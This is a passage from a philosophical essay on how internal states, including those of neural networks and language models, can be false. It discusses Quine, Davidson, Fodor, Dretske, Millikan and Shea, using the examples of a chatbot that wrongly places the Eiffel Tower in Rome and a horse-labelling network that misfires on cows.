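Eternal sentences can also do much of what Frege wanted false thoughts to do. Once a name and a date replace "the accused" and "the day of the murder", the sentence "The accused was in Rome on the day of the murder" may be false, but jurors can still consider it, deny it or put it after "if". Quine took a sentence to be a mathematical sequence of characters, which exists whether or not anyone says it or writes it down. Sentences in this sense are abstract objects built out of classes, and they have a clear standard of identity, since two sentences are the same exactly when they have the same characters in the same order.

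*The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy* (Soames, 2012) points out that when we say it is necessary that all squares are rectangles, what we are calling necessary does not seem to be a sentence. The English sentence "All squares are rectangles" could have meant something false. Sentences therefore seem unable to do at least one job, but Quine would have said that nothing needs to do it. He thought that "necessarily" has only a modest everyday use, such as marking a claim that speaker and hearer already take for granted. Most people would think, though, that squares had to be rectangles whatever anyone took for granted, and Quine has to deny that this is a further fact.

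### Believing a sentence true

Propositions were also supposed to be what people believe. Here too Quine proposed to use sentences. Instead of saying that Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline, we can say:

> Tom believes-true "Cicero denounced Catiline".

He chose the awkward verb to make it sound less odd that the object of a belief is a sentence. On this account, the Rome model believes-true "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Its belief is false because the sentence is false, and the sentence is false because the tower is not in Rome. For a believer *w* and an eternal sentence *s*:

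$$w \text{ falsely believes } s \iff w \text{ believes-true } s \ \text{ and } s \text{ is not true}$$

The argument from false belief required something that exists whether or not the belief is true, and a sentence meets that requirement. We also don't need impossible worlds to tell apart the beliefs of the two cashiers who get different wrong answers to 7 + 5, because the cashiers believe-true different sentences.

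A believer need not understand the sentence. Quine says that a cat can believe "A mouse is in there". The words belong to the person making the report, who imagines being in the cat's place and says what would come naturally there. So an English speaker can report the Rome model's answers in French with the same English sentence as its answers in English. The believer's contribution is an internal state. Quine described accepting a sentence as a disposition to assent to it, and a disposition as a hypothetical state of the believer's internal mechanism. (Some later philosophers put sentences inside the believer's head, which is a different theory.)

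The account distinguishes too many objects of belief. "7 + 5 = 13" and "5 + 7 = 13" are different sentences, and if we counted every such variant, two people who agree on three things might agree on infinitely many. This didn't bother Quine, because he thought it was odd to count beliefs at all.

Reports about a particular object cause more trouble. Suppose again that a model places "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome and "the Iron Lady" in Paris. We can describe its confusion well by saying that it believes-true two sentences. But quoting sentences can't settle whether there is a tower that the model believes to be in Rome, because that question is about the tower itself, whatever we call it. Quine's own example was Ralph, who suspects a man he has seen lurking near a sensitive installation and admires a pillar of society named Bernard J. Ortcutt, without realizing that they are the same man. Quine's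 advice on whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy was to question Ralph, list the sentences he believes, and not expect a better answer.

### Church's German reader

The logician Alonzo Church argued that replacing propositions with sentences changes what a belief report means. The same string of letters could mean different things in different languages, so Quine's report has to specify the language, as in 'Tom believes-true in English "Cicero denounced Catiline"'. If we translate this report into German, the quoted words stay in English because the report is about an English sentence. A German speaker who knows no English will therefore not learn from it what Tom believes about Cicero. But she would learn this from a German translation of the ordinary report, "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline".

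Quine replied that this argument relies on sameness of meaning, a notion he had already rejected. He thought his version served the purposes of the ordinary one well enough, or at least those that seemed worth serving, but he did not claim that the two meant the same.

That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the two reports differ in meaning, but we can restate Church's point without mentioning meaning. The German who hears the ordinary report, unlike the one who hears Quine's version, can look up Cicero in a German history book and find out whether Tom is right. Finding out whether somebody's belief is true is surely a purpose worth serving. Quine could say that a German reporter ought to quote a German sentence instead, but choosing that sentence requires translation, and according to Quine there may be no uniquely correct translation.

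Quine's worry about "in English" was different. He thought it unclear when two people speak the same language. He preferred to say that Tom believes-true the sentence in a particular speaker's sense, usually that of the person making the report. He also liked the idea of giving up objects of belief altogether. "Believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would then be a single complex predicate, which describes the model much as "sleeps" describes a person. We would not need to say what the object of a belief is, but we could no longer say that there is something the model and a tourist both believe. The inference about the tourist whose beliefs are all false would fail too, since it needs a *p* that she believes. In 1992 Quine went back to treating sentences as the objects of belief.

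### Could one belief have two truth values?

Indeterminacy seems to lead to an absurd conclusion about the people who accept *A*, if both linguists are right:

1. In accepting *A*, they believe that space is flat.
2. In accepting *A*, they believe that space is curved.
3. To accept *A* is to have one belief.
4. So the belief that space is flat is the same as the belief that space is curved.
5. But if space is flat, the first belief is true and the second is false. So one belief is both true and false.

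Quine can reject the first two claims as they stand, because each is correct only relative to a translation manual. He warned that switching manuals from one sentence to the next may produce incoherent results. Similarly, a church may be on the left for a person walking north and on the right for a person walking south, but this doesn't make left and right the same.

The indeterminacy of translation also affects belief reports. Robert Kirk had pointed out that two linguists who translate a sentence differently will also disagree, in plain English, about what its speaker said. Quine accepted this and approved of Gilbert Harman's conclusion that propositional attitudes are really attitudes to sentences. If there were propositions that both languages could express, translation would be determinate, and if translation were determinate, it would be reasonable to posit propositions. Quine's case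 against propositions therefore depends heavily on indeterminacy, his most disputed claim.

His reply avoids the contradiction, but it also implies that whether somebody is mistaken depends on the translation manual. If space is flat, the first linguist will say that these people are not wrong about it, the second will say that they are, and Quine thinks there is nothing more to find out. This is hard to believe, because whether somebody has made a mistake does not seem to depend on who is translating. The problem is less pressing when somebody speaks our own language, because we usually take the words at face value, and then "Rome" refers to Rome. An English speaker who does this with the Rome model can say that it is wrong. For Quine, though, taking words at face value is also a choice of manual.

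### The double standard

Quine kept belief reports for daily life but left them out when "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", a policy he called a double standard. A description of that structure would include only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. We could quote people word for word in it, but not report what they believe.

Quine's reason comes from how we report speech. When we quote somebody directly, we record a sound, almost as we might record a bird call. When we report her speech in our own words, we imagine ourselves in her state of mind and say what would be natural for us in that state. How far we may depart from her words depends on why we are reporting them. If she called a man "the commissioner", Quine thought that whether we may report her as talking about "that scoundrel" depends on what she thought of him, not on his character. A report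 in our own words can be more or less faithful, but often there is no strict standard for calling it true or false. Quine thought belief reports were worse still, because often there are no words to compare them with.

The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano argued that we cannot explain words such as "believes" in terms that do not already involve the mind, and concluded that the mind needs a science of its own. Quine accepted the argument, but his view that meaning is indeterminate led him to conclude that no such science was worth having. If there is often no fact about what somebody's words mean, there will often be no fact about what she believes, and a science of belief would lack a subject.

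By 1992 Quine had come to accept that reports that somebody believes a quoted sentence fit into the language of logic and are indispensable to the social sciences and everyday life. He also adopted Donald Davidson's *anomalous monism*, on which each instance of a belief is a physical state, but we group these states in ways that physical science cannot reproduce. Quine's example was perceiving that it is raining. Tom sometimes sees drops on a window and sometimes hears them on a roof, and his brain does different things each time. Other people's brains differ even more. We use the same words, "perceives that it is raining", for all these events, but a neurologist would have no practical way of describing what they have in common.

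This brings Quine fairly close to Chalmers's view that a purely algorithmic account would miss generalizations. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" groups the activations behind all the Rome model's wrong answers. Quine would say that we supply the sentence. But he also thought that some neural trait must unite Tom's perceptions of rain, since Tom had learned to use one sentence for all of them. By the same reasoning, something about the model's activations probably unites the cases in which it places the tower in Rome, whether or not anyone can describe it briefly.

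## Can a state be false without being related to a proposition?

If somebody paints "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" on a wall, the sentence is false. We can explain why by saying that "the Eiffel Tower" refers to a certain tower, that "is in Rome" is true of whatever is in Rome, and that the tower is not in Rome. This explanation mentions a tower, a city and some words, but no proposition. Several philosophers have thought that an internal state can be false in much the same way.

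### Sentences in the head

In 1978 the American philosopher Hartry Field described the problem that makes this idea attractive. As Moran (1996) quotes him, believing and desiring appear to relate people to "non-linguistic entities called propositions". A materialist, who thinks that the mind is physical, then has to explain how a brain could be related to such things. Field's solution was to split the relation in two:

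$$X \text{ believes that } p \iff X \text{ stores, as a belief, an internal sentence } S, \text{ and } S \text{ means that } p$$

A person who stores a sentence is related to something physical in her head, and we can explain the sentence's meaning by what its parts refer to. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of internal sentences, called the system of these sentences the *language of thought*.

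In *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, Devitt (1990) supports this approach by arguing that propositions can play no causal role in the mind and so are not part of mental reality. He concludes that ordinary people are unlikely to be talking about propositions when they describe what is in someone's head. This last step is weak, because people mention numbers when they describe how hot a kettle is, even though numbers play no causal role in the kettle.

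Nothing in a brain or a neural network looks like a sentence, but Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, argues that sentences can be present without being visible, as they are on a cassette tape of an audiobook. He imagines a tiny screen in the head that displays English sentences, and asks what would make them the person's beliefs. They would have to correspond to what she believes (the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* would not do) and affect what she thinks and does. Suppose the screen shows "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and a device that scans the screen then adds "Sven loves pasta". If covering the second sentence stops the conclusion from appearing, that sentence was one of its causes.

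Now suppose that the state behind the Rome model's answers has a part *e* and a part *R*, which go together as a name and a predicate do. An object *satisfies* a predicate when the predicate is true of it. The theory needs these rules:

$$\text{ref}(e) = \text{the Eiffel Tower}$$

$$x \text{ satisfies } R \iff x \text{ is in Rome}$$

$$R(e) \text{ is true} \iff \text{ref}(e) \text{ satisfies } R$$

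The state is therefore true if and only if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The tower is in Paris, so the state is false. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to extend such rules to words like "not", "and" and "every", so that finitely many rules cover infinitely many sentences. The rules don't explain why *e* refers to the tower, which is a separate problem.

This theory does better than Russell's theory that a belief relates a mind to a list of objects. Othello's belief would be an internal sentence in which symbols for Desdemona and Cassio fill the two places of a symbol for loving:

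$$L(d,c) \text{ is true} \iff \text{ref}(d) \text{ loves } \text{ref}(c)$$

The rule gives the lover the first place. Russell never supplied a rule of this kind. Othello can't believe that loving Desdemonas Cassio, because *d* is a name and has no places to fill. If the symbols were arranged that way, the result would have no truth condition and so could not be false.

False beliefs about sums are also easy to explain. When a child believes that 7 + 5 = 13, one symbol refers to 12 by way of 7 and 5 and the other refers to 13, so the belief is false. A child who thinks the answer is 14 has a different sentence in her head. Similarly, a model that places "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome and "the Iron Lady" in Paris would have two symbols for one tower. Devitt treats Ralph, who both suspects and admires Bernard J. Ortcutt, in the same way, and finds nothing irrational or puzzling about him.

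### Maps

Many representations have no parts that work like names and predicates. Imagine a map of Europe with a small picture of the Eiffel Tower in the middle of Rome. The picture works a little like a name, but no part of the map means "is in Rome". What matters is where the picture is. If $f$ pairs each point on the paper with a point on the ground, then for any marker *m*:

$$\text{the map is accurate about } m \iff \text{ref}(m) \text{ is at } f(\text{position of } m)$$

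This map is wrong about the tower and may be right about everything else. If one of its forty markers is misplaced, we could call the whole map false, as we would call forty statements joined by "and" false if one of them was. But it is usually more helpful to say where the map is wrong. Inaccuracy also comes in degrees. A marker five metres out might matter to an archaeologist but not to a tourist, while this one, which is 1,100 kilometres out, will matter to both.

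A map that marks the Eiffel Tower in Rome is also wrong about how far the tower is from the Colosseum and which direction a traveller from Lyon should take to reach it. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't specify the distance to the Colosseum. So if a model's answers about distances and directions were all wrong in the way a single misplaced marker would predict, that would be some evidence that its state was more like a map than a sentence.

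Maps can't express everything that sentences can. An ordinary map can't show that the tower is in either Rome or Oslo without showing which, or that it isn't in Rome without placing it somewhere else. Mapmakers can add question marks and notes, but the notes are sentences.

Chalmers accepts that a mouse's map-like representation of places and a bee's representation of its surroundings aren't attitudes to propositions with a sentence-like structure. But he thinks their contents can still be true or false, and that we can specify those contents as sets of possible worlds or perhaps as spatial structures. He counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes. However, some philosophers have taken propositions to be sets of possible worlds, so it isn't obvious that map-like states can be false without being related to propositions.

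### Propositions as a scale

When we report that a kettle is at 90 degrees, we mention a number, but the number is not in the kettle and does not heat the water. According to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), philosophers including Paul Churchland, Robert Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Hartry Field began to argue in the late 1970s and early 1980s that "believes that it's sunny outside" works similarly. On this *measurement view*, we use propositions to keep track of internal states, as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures.

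Measurement, on the mathematical theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes, maps relations among things onto relations among numbers. With weights, for example, we choose numbers so that

$$a \text{ outweighs } b \iff m(a) > m(b), \qquad m(a \text{ and } b \text{ together}) = m(a) + m(b)$$

With beliefs, the causal relations among the states resemble the logical relations among the propositions. Given some geography, the proposition that the tower is in Rome entails that it is in Italy and rules out its being in Paris. Similarly, the Rome model's state tends to produce the answer that the tower is in Italy and to prevent the answer that it is in Paris. We can therefore use the proposition to predict what the state will do.

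In *The measure of mind*, Matthews (1994) treats the analogy as a threat to the usual view that believing is a relation. "The kettle is at 90 degrees" seems to report a relation between a kettle and a number, but it is true roughly because of how fast the water's molecules are moving. Likewise, "the model believes that the tower is in Rome" might be true because of a condition of the model, and not because of a relation to anything outside space and time.

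Weatherall (1996), in *What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology*, examines the claim that the analogy removes any need to posit sentences in a language of thought. The analogy removes one reason for positing them, since a kettle can be at 90 degrees without containing any numerals. But a digital thermometer contains numerals, so the analogy can't show that believers have no internal sentences.

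A more serious problem for the measurement view is that a belief can be false but a kettle's temperature can't. If only the proposition we use as an index is false, we haven't explained why the state itself is false and not just paired with a false proposition. Physicists can describe what temperature measures without mentioning the number 90. Someone who holds the measurement view needs a similar description of what makes a false proposition the right index for a state.

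A state might count as false because of what it makes the believer do. Michel Seymour's *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* roughly defines one kind of belief on which Pierre believes "London is pretty" if he behaves in a way that would satisfy his desires only if "London is pretty" were true. In this sense, even a dog can believe "There is a cat in the tree". The Rome model sends tourists to Rome, a plan that will get them to the tower only if the tower is there, so it believes something false. But the plan will also fail if Italian railway workers are on strike, and the model may have no opinion about that. Seymour also accepts that, in this sense, people believe everything their beliefs imply. His definition explains how there can be an error, but it needs to be narrower to identify which error it is.

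The comparison between Quine's two translation manuals and the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales also breaks down because one of his linguists concludes that the people they are studying are wrong about space, while the other concludes that they are right. Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of describing the same facts, so readings on the two scales never conflict about whether the water has boiled.

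### "Galileo said that"

Even if a state can be false without being related to a proposition, our reports of it might still refer to one. "Galileo said that the earth moves" seems to relate Galileo to something. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, agrees, but he thinks it relates Galileo to an utterance by the person making the report.

Davidson starts from the fact that almost any indicative sentence can follow "Galileo said that". There are infinitely many such reports, and people with finite minds understand them, so a theory of English should derive their truth conditions from a finite vocabulary and finitely many rules. This counts against the option Quine liked, which treats "said that the earth moves" as a single predicate with no structure that matters to its truth. English would then have infinitely many unrelated predicates of this kind.

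Treating the reported words as a quotation avoids this problem, because we can build a name for any sentence out of names for its letters. But Davidson thinks that it misdescribes what a reporter does. A reporter who only quotes "The earth moves" mentions a sentence and does not use it to say anything about the earth. When she reports Galileo in her own words, she uses words with the same import as his. Davidson calls her and Galileo *samesayers*, and analyses her report as two sentences:

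> Galileo said that. The earth moves.

Here "that" is a pointing word, as in "Look at that", and it points to what she is about to utter. The first sentence is true if and only if

$$\exists x\,(\text{Galileo's utterance } x \text{ and my next utterance make us samesayers})$$

Davidson's analysis explains why we can't freely swap names for the same thing when we report what someone said. "Scott said that Venus is an inferior planet" (one that orbits closer to the sun than the earth does) may be true, yet become false if we replace "Venus" with "the Evening Star", although the Evening Star is Venus. Davidson treats the report as two sentences, "Scott said that" and "Venus is an inferior planet", where "that" refers to the utterance of the second. The swap changes the second sentence, so "that" refers to a different utterance. "Venus" still refers to Venus, and nothing in the report refers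 to a proposition.

Biro (2021) argues in *What Galileo Said* that the analysis has trouble with tense. Suppose that in January a tourist says "It is snowing", and in July we report that she said that it was snowing. If we split this into "She said that. It was snowing", the second sentence on its own is about some unspecified time before July, but she was talking about the moment she spoke. The split also seems natural in only some languages at best, since Italian, Galileo's own language, uses *che* to introduce reported speech but *quello* to point at things.

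*You Can Say That Again* (Lepore and Loewer, 1989) discusses the account as covering reports of belief as well as speech. We could then say "The Rome model believes that. The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." The first sentence would be true if some state of the model matched the utterance that follows. The natural way to explain this match is that the state and the utterance express the same proposition, but that explanation still relates the state to a proposition.

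Davidson leaves samesaying unanalysed, and he does not explain it by propositions because of Quine's indeterminacy. Suppose a man says that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. We would probably now report him as having said that there was an orange in the refrigerator. But at some earlier point we could have credited him with either an odd belief about hippopotamuses or an odd word for oranges, and Davidson thinks that nothing would have settled which was right. Samesaying can allow more than one correct report, but it seems that a man either expressed a certain proposition or did not. Anyone who rejects indeterminacy can reject this argument and explain samesaying by propositions.

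### Is a truth condition just a proposition?

A believer in propositions might reply that these accounts avoid only the word "proposition". The rules for *R*(*e*) imply that the state is true if and only if the tower is in Rome. The map's marker is accurate if and only if the tower is at a certain spot. Both the state and the marker have a condition that the world may or may not meet and that other states could share. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, such a condition is a proposition.

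Whenever a state has a truth condition, we can indeed define a proposition and pair the state with it. We can also treat widths as abstract objects and pair a sofa with its width. But when a sofa's width exceeds a doorway's, the sofa gets stuck because its ends are too far apart, not because it is related to an abstract object. The distance between its ends is also why we assign it that width.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical view holds that a belief can be true or false *in virtue of* its relation to a proposition, which is a stronger claim than that the two can be paired. The rules for *R*(*e*) instead make the state false because of what its parts refer to, how they are combined and where the tower is. These facts also explain why we pair the state with the proposition that the tower is in Rome.

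There is a reason to prefer this order of explanation. On the classical view, as the same article explains, propositions have their truth conditions necessarily. The proposition that the earth moves could not have been true if and only if snow was white. Internal states could have had different truth conditions, since an engineer might build a network in which the same pattern of activations was about the Colosseum. If someone says that the Rome state is false because it is related to a false proposition, we still have to ask what relates it to that proposition and not to a true one about the Colosseum. The answer will have to connect the pattern with the tower somehow, and we can use that connection to explain the state's truth condition directly.

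A defender of propositions could still object that we used the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to state the truth condition, and relied on readers to grasp what it expresses. We did, but every explanation relies on sentences in this way. An engineer who explains why a bridge fell down also uses sentences, but her explanation is about steel rather than propositions.

### Shared mistakes and unspecified ones

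Shared contents are harder to do without when there is more than one believer. In one of Stich's examples, a lecturer called John thinks that war builds character, and he speaks about it so stirringly that many students come to believe it too. If the object of a belief is an internal sentence, John and each student have separate sentences, so it isn't clear what the "it" in "believe it too" refers to.

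Two chatbots might both send visitors to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, one because of a sentence-like state and the other because of a map-like state. They have little in common internally, but they make the same mistake. We can describe that mistake without positing an object they share, by saying that each puts the tower in Rome and the tower is not there. Similarly, two sofas can be equally wide without there being a third thing that is their width. The mistakes are also only approximately the same. The map gives the tower an exact position, say beside the Colosseum. If the tower stood in a Roman suburb, the sentence would be true, but the map would still be a few kilometres out. A defender of propositions can say that the chatbot with the map believes several propositions and shares only the less specific one, that the tower is in Rome, with the other chatbot. Someone who prefers matching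 can say that the two states match closely enough for anyone deciding which city to visit. Both descriptions seem adequate for merely identifying the mistake.

Two believers don't share a mistake just because their internal states are similar, either. Devitt imagines pointing at a horse and reporting that Tom believes it is a winner. But Tom has never seen that horse, and his belief is about another one that he couldn't tell apart from it. The report is false, even though it is right about everything inside Tom that affects his behaviour. So two gamblers with exactly similar internal states could be wrong about different horses. Whether we group beliefs by propositions or by matching, we have to consider what they are about.

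The hardest reports to paraphrase are those that don't specify a content at all. A user who has caught a chatbot in several errors might reasonably conclude that some of what it believes is false, without being able to give another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives a similar case, "Jack believes everything Jill believes". There is no that-clause in either report, and therefore no utterance for Davidson's "that" to point to. For a model *m*, we could generalize over propositions or over states:

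$$\exists p\,(m \text{ believes } p \ \text{ and } p \text{ is false})$$

$$\exists s\,(s \text{ is a belief state of } m \ \text{ and } s \text{ is false})$$

Generalizing over states works well when every belief has its own state. But suppose a model stores the correct heights of two towers but compares numbers badly, so it would always answer that the shorter one is taller. The model has a false belief, at least in the dispositional sense, although both stored heights are correct.

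Seymour's theory suggests another option, treating "some" as short for an endless series of alternatives: the model believes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and that sentence is false, or it believes "Lima is in Chile" and that sentence is false, and so on for every sentence. This handles the case of the two towers. But it has difficulty with beliefs that nobody can put into words, and Chalmers thinks we should be open to AI systems having attitudes that no sentence of our language expresses. Seymour allows the series to include sentences of merely possible languages, but people who object to propositions as obscure should probably also object to languages that nobody has ever spoken.

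Propositions are therefore most useful when we want to generalize about beliefs we can't list. That is a good reason to use them, much as physicists use numbers, but it does not show that any particular state is false because of its relation to a proposition.

### Truth conditions, indexes and encodings

A state might involve a proposition in several ways that are easy to confuse. A state *has truth conditions* if the world has to be a certain way for the state to be true. It is *indexed by a proposition* if somebody can use the proposition to classify the state and predict its effects. It *explicitly encodes a proposition* if it has parts that stand for the things the proposition is about, the parts are combined to represent those things as the proposition does, and the system uses the parts in that way. The table shows how a state can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

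| State | Has truth conditions? | Indexed by a proposition? | Explicitly encodes one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle's being at 90 degrees | No, because it can't be right or wrong | Yes, that the water is at 90 degrees | No |
| A map with the tower's marker in Rome | Yes, marker by marker | Yes, by many, including that the tower is in Rome | No, because no part of it stands for being in Rome |
| A disposition to agree that the shorter of two towers is taller | Yes | Yes | No, if the model stores only the heights |
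| The internal sentence *R*(*e*) | Yes | Yes, that the tower is in Rome | Yes |

The kettle example shows that we can index a state by a proposition even if the state could never be false. A state can also be false, like the map, without explicitly encoding the proposition we would use to report its error. So we can't tell how a model stores a mistake just because "It believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" predicts its answers. The model might have one sentence-like state, one misplaced marker, or several separate associations that happen to produce the same answer, and an engineer would have to repair each of these differently.

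## What makes an internal state wrong rather than right about something else?

The internal sentence *R*(*e*) is false only because *e* refers to the Eiffel Tower and not, say, to the Colosseum. So we can't say that the Rome model has made a mistake without saying what its states are about. If we are free to choose what they are about, we can always interpret them so that the model has made no mistake.

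### Six cows at night

Suppose a neural network labels photographs of animals. One of its internal states switches on, or *fires*, for 98 of 100 horses and 6 of 100 cows photographed at night, and never for anything else. We would naturally say the state means "horse", which makes 6 of its 104 firings errors. But we could also say it means "horse or cow at night", which makes all 104 correct. This is the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984.

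On the crudest causal theory, a state represents that a horse is present if and only if a horse's presence always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that this makes error impossible, because if a cow ever causes the state, cows become part of what it represents.

We might hope to do better by choosing the content that best fits the statistics. If we take the state's silence to mean that nothing of the relevant kind is there, three possible contents compare as follows:

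| What the state means | False alarms | Misses | Correct, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 6 | 2 | 192 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 96 | 104 |
| Thing that looks like a horse to this network | 0 | 0 | 200 |

"Horse" fits much better than "horse or cow at night", because if the state means the second, the network misses 94 cows as well as 2 horses. But "thing that looks like a horse to this network" fits perfectly, and we could invent a content like that for any state. So if we always choose the content that fits best, we will never find an error.

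Requiring only that horses cause most of the firings doesn't help. On a farm with 100 horses and 10,000 cows out at night, the same rates would give 98 firings for horses and 600 for cows. The network would be making a lot of mistakes, but its state would not have come to mean "cow".

An unusual cause doesn't always produce an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who thinks of a dog because she hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" No dog is present, but she hasn't mistaken anything for a dog. Likewise, text is the usual cause of a language model's horse-related states, and a model that reads about a horse has not thereby misjudged anything.

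### Learning and laws

Fred Dretske started from the idea that one thing can *indicate* another, as smoke indicates fire. A firing indicates a horse if there is a horse and if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse given a firing is 1. Over all our photographs, the probability is lower:

$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{firing}) = \frac{98}{104} \approx 0.94$$

If the horses were all photographed by day, then in daylight the probability of a horse given a firing is 1, so the firing indicates a horse. But indication can't be mistaken, since nothing indicates a horse unless there is one. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can have a function and fail to perform it, just as a broken thermometer still has the function of indicating temperature.

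In an early version of the theory, a learner's internal state acquires this function during training under good conditions, and later firings for anything else are errors. Fodor objected that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word. This objection has little force against a network whose weights stopped changing on a known date. His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a network is trained to recognize horses. If a cow at night had turned up just before training ended, the state would also have fired, so the network could equally be said to have learned "horse or cow at night". We can't answer that the teacher meant "horse", because the theory is supposed to explain content without assuming that anything already has it.

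A defender of Dretske could reply that the photograph of the cow would have carried the label "cow", and that training would then have weakened the response. That answer is fair for this network, although the labels have meaning only because of the people who wrote them. It is less helpful for language models, since most of their training text has no labels marking what is true.

Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows at night set off the state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows at night would stop too, but horses could still set it off if cows at night stopped. The state therefore means "horse", and the other six firings are errors. Researchers could test this roughly by retraining one copy of the network to ignore horses and another to ignore cows at night. If cows at night still set off the state in the first copy, their effect would not depend on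 that of horses, and Fodor could not count those firings as errors.

Fodor's theory requires every other cause of the state to depend on horses in this way. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that microelectrodes could produce almost any state in a brain, whatever usually causes it. Researchers routinely do something similar in neural networks by setting activations directly. They could activate the horse state even in a network that no longer responded to horses. Fodor's theory would then imply that the state does not mean "horse" even in the original network.

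Another difficulty is that horses set off the state by producing patterns of pixels. Suppose for simplicity that there is just one such pattern. If the pattern stopped setting off the state, horses would stop setting it off too. But if horses changed their appearance, the pattern would still set it off. The horses' effect on the state therefore depends on the pattern's effect and not the reverse, which implies that the state means the pattern, and that the network was right about the six cows if they produced the same pattern.

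### What training selected

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive. According to Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, this makes pumping the heart's function, which a stopped heart fails to perform. On *teleosemantic* theories, misrepresentation is a similar failure. A state's function is what evolution or learning selected it to do, and the state can keep that function even when it fails to perform it.

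In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the same role as natural selection. Training favours weights that reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, much as natural selection favours traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes supply a standard of success. If the horse state survived training because it helped the network label horses, its six firings for cows are errors.

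An advantage of Millikan's theory is that a state can represent something without being a reliable sign of it. The state only needs to have matched the world often enough in the past to be useful. So a state that now fires mostly for cows can still mean "horse".

But the same history of selection can support different contents. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things because, in the past, most such things were food. Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet that someone flicks past it. Millikan asks what had to be true for the snapping to feed the frog's ancestors, and concludes that the frog's perceptual state means that there is frog food there. On her theory, the state is false. Neander, who discusses toads, argues that the state has the function of responding to something small, dark and moving. On her theory, the state is true, even though the pellet isn't food. Similarly, Millikan's approach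 would probably count the network's six firings as errors. Neander's might count them as correct responses to a horse-like shape, and locate the mistake in the step from the shape to the label.

Paul Pietroski invented animals called kimu to show that Millikan's approach can assign the wrong content to a state. A mutation lets kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at something red. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in a kimu means something like "no snorf here", but "red" seems a more natural interpretation. Developers could create a similar mismatch if they rewarded a chatbot for something that merely tends to accompany what its states respond to.

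A reader commenting on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, raised a different difficulty. If no ancestor ever met a cow at night, evolution never selected against mistaking one for a horse. Likewise, if the training photographs included no cows at night, training never discouraged the network from responding to them as it does to horses. The reader suggested looking at future selection instead. But then what the developers do next year would determine whether the network's response today is an error. Two identical copies of the network could differ in what they get wrong today because somebody will later retrain one and delete the other.

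A better answer is that horses in the training set explain why the state survived, and cows don't. But things that looked like horses explain it about equally well. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories.

Teleological theories also make the content of present thoughts depend on the past, as Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. If a random number generator happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights as our network, the resulting network would put the same wrong labels on the same six cows. Strictly speaking, though, it would misrepresent nothing, because no selection would have given its states a function. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but it seems odd because an engineer would fix both networks in the same way.

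### Success and inference

Nicholas Shea's theory also uses functions, but it puts more weight on how a system succeeds at its tasks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes his view that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". In a network that labels horses, the six firings explain six wrong labels, so they are errors. If developers had instead trained a similar network to make a car brake for large animals, the six firings would explain why the car stopped in time, and the state might mean "large animal". This seems right, since the two networks use the state for different things.

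For Shea, a state can carry information either by correlating with something or by belonging to a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Shea calls the second *structural correspondence*, and a map-like set of states in the Rome model would carry information this way. The system also has to use the correspondence, because any large collection of numbers will mirror something. Even then, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, several things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which of them the states represent.

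Yetman objects to tying representation to success. If he holds a map of Toronto upside down and takes only half the turns it indicates, he will reliably get lost, but he still has a map of Toronto. Similarly, a network's later layers could misread accurate internal states. The network would then give wrong answers even though those states were right, and an engineer would want to repair the later layers.

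According to another family of theories, a state's content depends on its *inferential role*, meaning what leads to the state and what the state leads to. Our state means "horse" if it leads the network to predict hooves and a mane. If it leads the network to predict only four legs and a tail, which cows also have, then its response to cows is not an error. This approach suits language models, whose states have many connections to one another but few direct connections to horses.

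The difficulty is deciding which inferences count. The Rome model infers that anyone who wants to climb the Eiffel Tower should go to Rome. If every inference helps to fix its meaning, then "the Eiffel Tower" doesn't mean to the model what it means to us, so once again the model may not be wrong about *our* tower. We could count only the inferences that are correct purely because of what the words mean, but Quine denied that there is a principled way to pick those out.

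### Same weights, different towers

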